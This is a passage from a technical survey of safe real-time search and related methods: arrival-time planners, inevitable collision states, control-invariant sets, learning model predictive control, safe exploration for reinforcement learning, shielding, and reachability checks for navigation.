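On the game map, the algorithms performed similarly to one another with fewer than 5 expansions per move and with more than 100. At low budgets between these extremes, MedATFS reached the goal significantly sooner than RTAS and PLRTS. It updates the same static values as PLRTS, but beats it because it also learns how the cost at the current state depends on time. Thomas and colleagues conclude that their methods beat classical approaches "under a variety of conditions". According to Thomas and Ruml, each of the three did best at some budgets, and less thorough learning became more worthwhile as more time was available for search.

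The budgets count expansions, and the reported times leave out time spent only on computation. MaxATFS's extra learning therefore seems to use no budget or time, but an agent with a strict time limit would have to do less lookahead to fit it in.

The planners could perform about 700,000 expansions per second, so 100 expansions take about a seventh of a millisecond. A single robot would usually have far more time. But a game that allows one millisecond for 50 characters would leave each about 14 expansions, in the range where the choice of algorithm made a difference.

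### Can the agent still get trapped?

The 2024 paper proves that the learned values never overestimate the true cost, but not that the agent reaches its goal. Thomas and Ruml later showed that MaxATFS is complete. RTAS and MedATFS have the same flaw as LRTA*, so they need the pathmax repair before the proof covers them.

These results assume that a goal is reachable from every state, which excludes dead ends. Safe intervals don't guarantee this. Suppose an alcove is free until time 20, but an obstacle blocks its only exit from time 5 until time 30. An agent may enter at time 4 and wait there. If it is still there at time 5, it is in a dead end, because it can't leave before an obstacle reaches the alcove.

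Real-time SIPP requires the planner to keep the agent safe. Because the obstacles' movements are known, the planner can rule out any action that would cause a collision. But unlike SafeRTS, the three algorithms don't look for a path to a safe state before they commit to a move. The random intervals in the tests could also create traps like the alcove.

Arrival-time functions seem well suited to adding such a check. A safety predicate could mark every state whose interval never ends, since the agent can wait there forever, as in a bunker. For any path to such a state, β is the time by which the agent must leave. If the far side of the street is a permanent refuge, the robot in the earlier example is comfortable until time 27, and the planner can compute this without searching again at every step. This predicate would not have helped in the 2024 tests, where every cell eventually became blocked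 for good.

### When the planner can't predict the obstacles

All of this depends on knowing where the obstacles will be. If an obstacle changes course, a safe interval may end early.

Uncertainty also removes the guarantee of reaching the goal. Cannon and colleagues describe a robot with a short route and a long one. An obstacle blocks the short route whenever the robot starts along it, then moves aside whenever the robot turns towards the long route. If the planner can't anticipate this, the robot may go back and forth forever, even though the long route is always open. PLRTA* is guaranteed to reach a goal only when there are no moving obstacles and a goal is reachable from every state.

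A moving obstacle can still hit an agent that has reached its goal. In one of Cannon and colleagues' scenarios, an obstacle approaches a robot that is already at its goal. PLRTA* kept the robot there as long as it could, moved it aside to let the obstacle pass, and then brought it back. A competing planner, designed to stop searching once it reached the goal, left the robot where it was, and the obstacle hit it. A safety predicate that marks every goal as safe would allow the same kind of collision.

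Unreliable predictions also make it riskier to commit to several actions at once. Cheng tried this with PLRTA* to give the planner more time for each search. At first it did worse than committing to one action at a time, partly because the last few actions lay at the edge of the lookahead and could lead into a wall. In the final version, the agent commits to at most one more action than in the previous round and abandons the plan if the predicted cost rises by more than 10 per cent. Together with a less optimistic estimate of the cost to the goal, this beat PLRTA* in most of the scenarios tested, especially difficult ones with little lookahead. The new estimate gave no clear advantage on its own, so the improvement probably came from the extra planning time.

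## How do robotics and reinforcement learning keep an agent in a safe set?

Safe real-time search assumes that the planner can predict the result of every action and that a user has marked some states as safe. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and reinforcement learning work on the same problem under different assumptions. Their methods differ in what the agent knows about the rules of its world, who decides which states are safe, and whether the safe set grows with experience.

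### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists usually define danger by collisions, not by whether the agent can still reach its goal. In *Inevitable collision states*, Fraichard and Asama define an inevitable collision state as one from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever it does. The definition covers fixed and moving obstacles and accounts for the robot's momentum. A car at speed 4 with only 5 free cells before a wall is in such a state.

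*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a planning textbook, explains that the set of states from which a robot cannot avoid a collision is almost the same as the obstacles at low speeds but grows sharply as the robot goes faster. Stopping distance in racetrack also grows sharply with speed, from 6 cells at speed 4 to 45 at speed 10.

Inevitable collision states and dead ends overlap but are not the same. An agent that can never leave its bunker to reach its goal is in a dead end, even though nothing will ever hit it. The earlier racing car was in an inevitable collision state because it could not stop before the wall, but it was not in a dead end because it could still reach the finish.

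As with dead ends, a planner can prove that a collision is avoidable by finding one trajectory that stays clear of obstacles forever, but it must rule out every trajectory to prove that a collision is inevitable. A safety proof provides such a collision-free trajectory if it ends in a state where the agent can remain unharmed, such as being parked on a track with no moving obstacles. A comfortable state with such a proof is therefore never an inevitable collision state.

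In a crowd, avoiding every inevitable collision state can leave a robot with almost nowhere to go. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, note that the robot then has to stop and wait too often. They estimate the probability of a collision from each state and let the robot accept a certain level of risk. They also take into account that people and other robots may move out of the way. PLRTA* similarly allows some risk by adding the chance of a collision to the cost of an action.

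### Always keeping a way to brake

A robot that replans in short cycles can avoid inevitable collision states by always keeping a way to brake. It accepts a new plan only if, at the end of the next cycle, it could still stop without hitting anything. If the planner finds no such plan in time, the robot carries out the braking manoeuvre it checked in the previous cycle.

Suppose a car in the corridor replans at every step and is travelling at speed 4 with 10 free cells ahead. If it accelerates to speed 5, it will have 5 free cells left and need 10 to stop, so the planner rejects that move. If it keeps its speed, it will have 6 cells left and need 6 to stop, so the planner accepts the move, but the car then has to brake on the next step.

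This is close to the rule for comfortable states, where the safe state is a stopped robot and the safety proof is the braking manoeuvre. The planner saves time by checking one fixed manoeuvre instead of searching for a path. For a car at speed 5, it simulates only five steps. But it will reject a state from which the car could stop only by steering into a side road, even though a search guided by d_safe might find that path.

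Braking is less useful when the obstacles move. Some planners offer only passive safety, which means the robot will be at rest if a collision becomes inevitable. An agent in the traffic domain that stopped outside a bunker would meet this standard but could still be hit. Other planners guarantee only that no collision will happen within a fixed number of seconds.

### Sets that the agent never has to leave

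Control engineers call a set of states control-invariant if, from every state in it, some control keeps the system in the set. The set of states in which a car is stationary is control-invariant, because the car stays stationary if it doesn't accelerate. The set of traffic states in which the agent is in a bunker is also control-invariant, because waiting there always leads to another state in the set. Control invariance is therefore easier to satisfy than premise A5 of SafeRTS, which requires an identity action, one that leaves the state unchanged.

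Engineers can work backwards from a control-invariant set to find all the states from which the system can reach it. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, describe this as a series of sets:

K₀ = the control-invariant set

Kⱼ = all permitted states from which some control leads into Kⱼ₋₁

If K₀ contains the stationary cars in the corridor, K₁ also contains cars at speed 1. K₂ adds cars at speed 2 with at least 1 free cell, K₃ adds cars at speed 3 with at least 3, and K₄ adds cars at speed 4 with at least 6. Together, these sets contain every state with a path to safety. The comfortable states are those for which the agent has found one.

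The viability kernel is the largest control-invariant set without collisions. From any state outside it, a collision is inevitable. Finding the whole kernel is difficult, especially when obstacles move. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either too cautious or give no proper guarantee. The paper's method guarantees safety forever only in two special cases. A real-time search agent needs much less information, because it only has to check the states it might enter next.

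### Learning a safe set from successful runs

Model predictive control follows much the same cycle as real-time search. At each step, the controller uses a model to plan N steps ahead, applies the first control and plans again. It has a similar weakness, since a plan can look good for N steps but end with a car moving too fast to stop. Engineers usually prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a control-invariant set computed beforehand.

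Rosolia and Borrelli instead build this set from the system's own experience. Their method, learning model predictive control, is for tasks that the system repeats from the same starting state, such as laps by a racing car:

1. The system completes the task once, however slowly. A racing car could follow the track at very low speed.
2. The controller stores every state from that run as a safe set. For each one it also stores Q, the cost the system paid to get from there to the end.
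3. On the next run, the controller looks for the N-step plan with the lowest total of the cost of its steps and the Q value of its final state. The final state must be in the stored set.
4. The system applies the first control in the plan, and the controller plans again from the new state.
5. After the run, the controller adds the new states and their costs. If a state appears in several runs, Q is the lowest of its recorded costs.

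The proof that the controller always has a valid plan (Theorem 1) resembles the earlier argument about remembered paths. Each plan ends in a stored state, and the controller has a record of the control the system applied there on an earlier run. After the first step, the controller can keep the rest of its plan and add that control to the end. The extended plan again ends in a stored state, so the same argument applies at the next step.

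The controller can always use this plan, and it switches to another only if that plan costs no more. The cost therefore never increases from one run to the next (Theorem 2).

In one simulation, a car had to travel 54 units around an obstacle, starting and finishing at rest. It could change its speed by at most 1 per step. The first run took 39 steps, and the next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. Without the obstacle, the trip would take at least 15 steps, so the final run was at most one step longer than the shortest possible.

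A larger stored set doesn't necessarily make the controller much better. In a simpler test, the learning controller's first run lowered the cost from 57.20 to 49.93. Between the first and ninth runs, the set grew from 62 states to 182, but the cost fell only to 49.92.

### How stored runs compare with cached comfort and learned h values

The stored set plays the same role as the comfort marks that S0 and SafeRTS keep, since the agent knows a path to safety from every state in it. SafeRTS can mark a state as comfortable after finding a path to safety in its model, even if the agent has never been there, whereas learning model predictive control adds only states that the system has visited on a successful run.

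Q is the cost of a route the system has taken, so it is never below the true cost, and it falls as the system finds better routes. An admissible h is never above the true cost and rises as the agent learns. In the car example, Q at the start state fell from 39 to 16, while an admissible h could have started at zero and risen to at most 16.

This makes Q safer to follow. Every state with a Q value has a recorded route to the goal, so a controller that follows Q won't keep revisiting the same small group of states. But Q is available only after a complete successful run, which an agent in the traffic or racetrack domain doesn't have on its first attempt.

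Q also keeps the system close to routes it already knows. A plan can leave the stored states to try a shortcut, but it must return to one of them within N steps. If every run so far has passed to the left of a large obstacle, the controller may never find a shorter route on the right. Rosolia and Borrelli's proof that the final route is optimal applies only to strictly convex problems, and steering around an obstacle is not a convex problem.

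Both theorems require a first successful run and a model that predicts every step exactly. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge that none of the guarantees hold under disturbances. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) extends the method to uncertain linear systems. The extended method uses a robust control-invariant set: from any state in the set, some control keeps the system inside it despite the uncertainty.

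### Exploring when the way back is uncertain

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error and may not know what its actions do. Many exploration methods have strong guarantees, but these usually assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Like safe explorability, ergodicity rules out dead ends.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) replaces this assumption with a limit on the agent's behaviour. If someone recalls the agent at a random moment, it must be able to return to its home state with probability at least δ, which the user chooses. The limit doesn't require certainty because a robot helicopter, for example, always has some small chance of crashing.

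The agent must also know how to get back. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent can move to a place with two possible ways home. Exactly one works, with equal probability for each, and the agent doesn't know which. They consider the move unsafe even though a way home certainly exists. Comfort involves the same distinction between whether a way back exists and whether the agent knows it.

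The agent can't average over its uncertainty either. Suppose a rover could enter a ditch, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the ramp out is too steep to climb. In an averaged model, each attempt to leave has a 50 per cent chance of success, so the rover would almost certainly get out within ten attempts. In reality, either every attempt succeeds or none does, so the rover has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck forever.

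Safety also depends on how often the agent takes a risk, so a state can't be labelled safe or unsafe on its own. If crossing a ridge carries a 2 per cent risk of getting stranded, one crossing leaves a 98 per cent chance of returning, but three leave about 94 per cent. With δ = 0.95, the agent may cross the ridge once but not three times.

Deciding whether any policy meets the return requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. The planner first finds the best policy for returning home, with a penalty for each uncertain step. It then finds the best exploration policy that still leaves a high enough chance of return. Every policy that meets the stricter condition is safe enough, but the condition also rules out some policies that are safe enough. In a small grid example, it overestimated the risk of failure by a factor of two.

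They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars measuring 2 km by 1 km. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it permanently. They measured how much each version reduced uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
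| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious versions, accepting more risk led to more exploration. When the required chance of return was 100 per cent, the rover could not explore safely at all. These figures come from one map, so the exact differences may not carry over to other terrain. But the safety requirement also increased the share of the map that the agent explored in random grid worlds.

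### Expanding the safe set one measurement at a time

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) consider an agent that knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state has a safety value, and the agent must stay in states whose value is above a threshold. It can measure a state's value, with some error, only by visiting that state.

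The agent can still judge places it hasn't visited, because nearby places have similar safety values. Suppose the threshold is 5, the value can change by at most 2 per metre, and the agent is confident that the value at one place is at least 10. Then every place within 2.5 metres must be safe.

Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts from a small set of states that the user knows to be safe. It adds a state only if the state passes three tests:

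- Its safety value is probably above the threshold.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current set.
- The agent can return from it to the current set through states that are probably safe.

The agent then chooses a place where a measurement might expand the set, picking the one whose safety value is most uncertain if there are several, and takes the shortest safe path there. After each measurement, the algorithm updates its estimates and repeats the tests.

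SafeMDP's test of whether the agent can return is much like a safety proof, with the current safe set as its target. In safe real-time search, the user's predicate also applies to states the agent has never visited. A SafeMDP agent, however, has to extend its safe set outwards from the starting states, so it may never discover a safe area on the far side of a dangerous one.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds almost all of the area it can safely explore. The proof assumes that the agent starts with a set of safe states that can all reach one another, knows exactly where its actions lead, and has correct limits on how quickly the safety value changes and how large the measurement errors are.

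SafeMDP was tested on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the limit was set at 25 to leave a margin. The rover explored more than 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach, and it never attempted an unsafe move. It got stuck when the algorithm ignored the need to return, and it tried to cross the edge of a crater when the algorithm ignored the slope limit.

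The theorem doesn't cover this test, because the researchers used much less cautious settings. The algorithm's margin for error depends on a parameter β, which the theorem sets to

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

Here B limits how irregular the safety value can be, γ measures how much t measurements can reveal, and δ is now the accepted probability of failure. With δ = 0.05, the coefficient of γ is already about 8,000 at the first measurement. The experiment used β = 2 throughout, so the proof does not cover the version that performed well, as was also true of SafeRTS.

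### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a separate program that prevents a learning agent from taking actions that could break a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts. The user provides the rule and a simplified model of everything the environment might do.

The computation treats the problem as a game between the agent and the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does within the model. These states form a control-invariant set, with the extra requirement that the agent can stay inside it against any such behavior. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to keep the agent in this set.

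In one example, an agent controls the valve that fills a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve could open again. Within these limits, the agent can learn how to heat the water with the least energy.

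The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. If it replaces actions, it must stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe ones.

A rule like the one about the valve depends on what happened earlier. A safety predicate is evaluated on one state at a time, so it could express this rule only if the state included the time since the last change.

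Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent always obeys the rule and that the shield blocks no more actions than necessary. Both results depend on the model of the environment. If up to 3 litres could actually flow in per second, opening the valve when the tank held 93 litres could make it overflow. If the user assumed up to 5 litres per second to guard against this, the shield would block opening the valve whenever the tank held more than 84 litres, even if the real limit was 2 litres per second.

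### Checking short-term goals during flight

A more recent method checks a learned controller while the robot is moving. *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a simulated quadcopter. A planner such as A* chooses waypoints, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning flies the quadcopter towards them.

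Flying straight to the next waypoint might cause a collision, so the planner considers several closer targets along the way. It starts with the one nearest the waypoint and estimates all the positions the quadcopter could occupy over a short period, such as two seconds. If any of these positions overlaps the predicted position of an obstacle, the planner tries the next target.

RTFS also tries its preferred targets first and moves on when a safety proof fails. But Potteiger and colleagues check for collisions only within the chosen period. They don't require the quadcopter to have a way to stop afterwards, so it could end the period in an inevitable collision state. If no target passes the check, the method needs outside help, whereas a planner with a stored path to safety could follow that path.

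The estimated positions aren't guaranteed to include everywhere the quadcopter might go either. At each step, the planner represents the possible states as a box, but calculates the controller's response only for the state at its centre. This saves time, but the controller might respond differently near the box's edges.

The researchers ran the method on a small onboard computer, in a simulated neighbourhood the controller had not seen in training. With both fixed and moving obstacles, the quadcopter reached its destination at least 1.7 times faster than with a leading alternative. They counted collisions, timeouts and cases with no safe target as failures. Failures increased when the planner assumed constant control during each check, which suggests that predicting the controller's responses is worthwhile despite the approximation.

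### Which methods meet a deadline for every action?

A robot that can't safely pause needs an answer before its current action ends. The methods differ in whether they can guarantee one:

| Method | What the agent knows | What defines the safe set | Does the set grow? | Fixed time limit per action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRTS and RTFS | Exact rules | The user's predicate and known paths to marked states | Yes, through search | Yes, counted in expansions |
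| Braking check | Its own dynamics and predicted obstacles | A clear braking path | No | Yes, if the braking path has a maximum length |
| Learning model predictive control | Exact rules | Earlier successful runs | Yes, after each run | Not in its original form |
| Return with probability δ | A range of possible rules | The home state and δ | More policies may qualify as the agent learns | No |
| SafeMDP | Where actions lead, but not which places are dangerous | Starting states, a threshold and measurements | Yes, after each measurement | No |
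| Shielding | A simplified model of the environment | A formal rule | No | Yes, once the shield exists |
| Potteiger and colleagues' method | Its own dynamics and predicted obstacles | No predicted collision within a short period | No | Yes |

A shield is quick to use because it only looks up which actions are allowed. Most of the work happens beforehand, and the user has to repeat it if the rule or the model of the environment changes. Cserna and colleagues designed their algorithms to avoid such lengthy preparation, so that an agent can plan for whatever goal it currently has.

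Potteiger and colleagues' planner meets its deadline by dividing the available time equally among the possible targets. For each target, it starts with a rough estimate of where the quadcopter could go, then repeats the calculation with smaller time steps until that target's time runs out. A rougher estimate covers a larger area, so with less time the planner may reject a safe target.

Learning model predictive control has to end each plan at a stored state, and choosing which one makes the calculation slow. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) reduces the work for linear systems by also allowing plans to end between stored states. This is valid because averaging two successful runs gives another valid run. Averaging can fail when there is an obstacle, since the average of a route to its left and one to its right may go through it. Researchers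 have used this shortcut in a real-time racing controller, but the guarantees don't generally apply there.

The proof of Theorem 1 suggests another way to meet a deadline. If the controller runs out of time, it can reuse the rest of its previous plan and add the recorded control to the end. The resulting plan is valid and needs almost no computation, although a better plan may exist.

Moldovan and Abbeel's method took an average of 4.6 to 10.9 seconds to plan each step on Mars, depending on the required chance of return, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration. A faster computer would reduce these times but would not guarantee a maximum. A rover on stable ground can stand still while it plans, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover more than 100 metres in 10.9 seconds.
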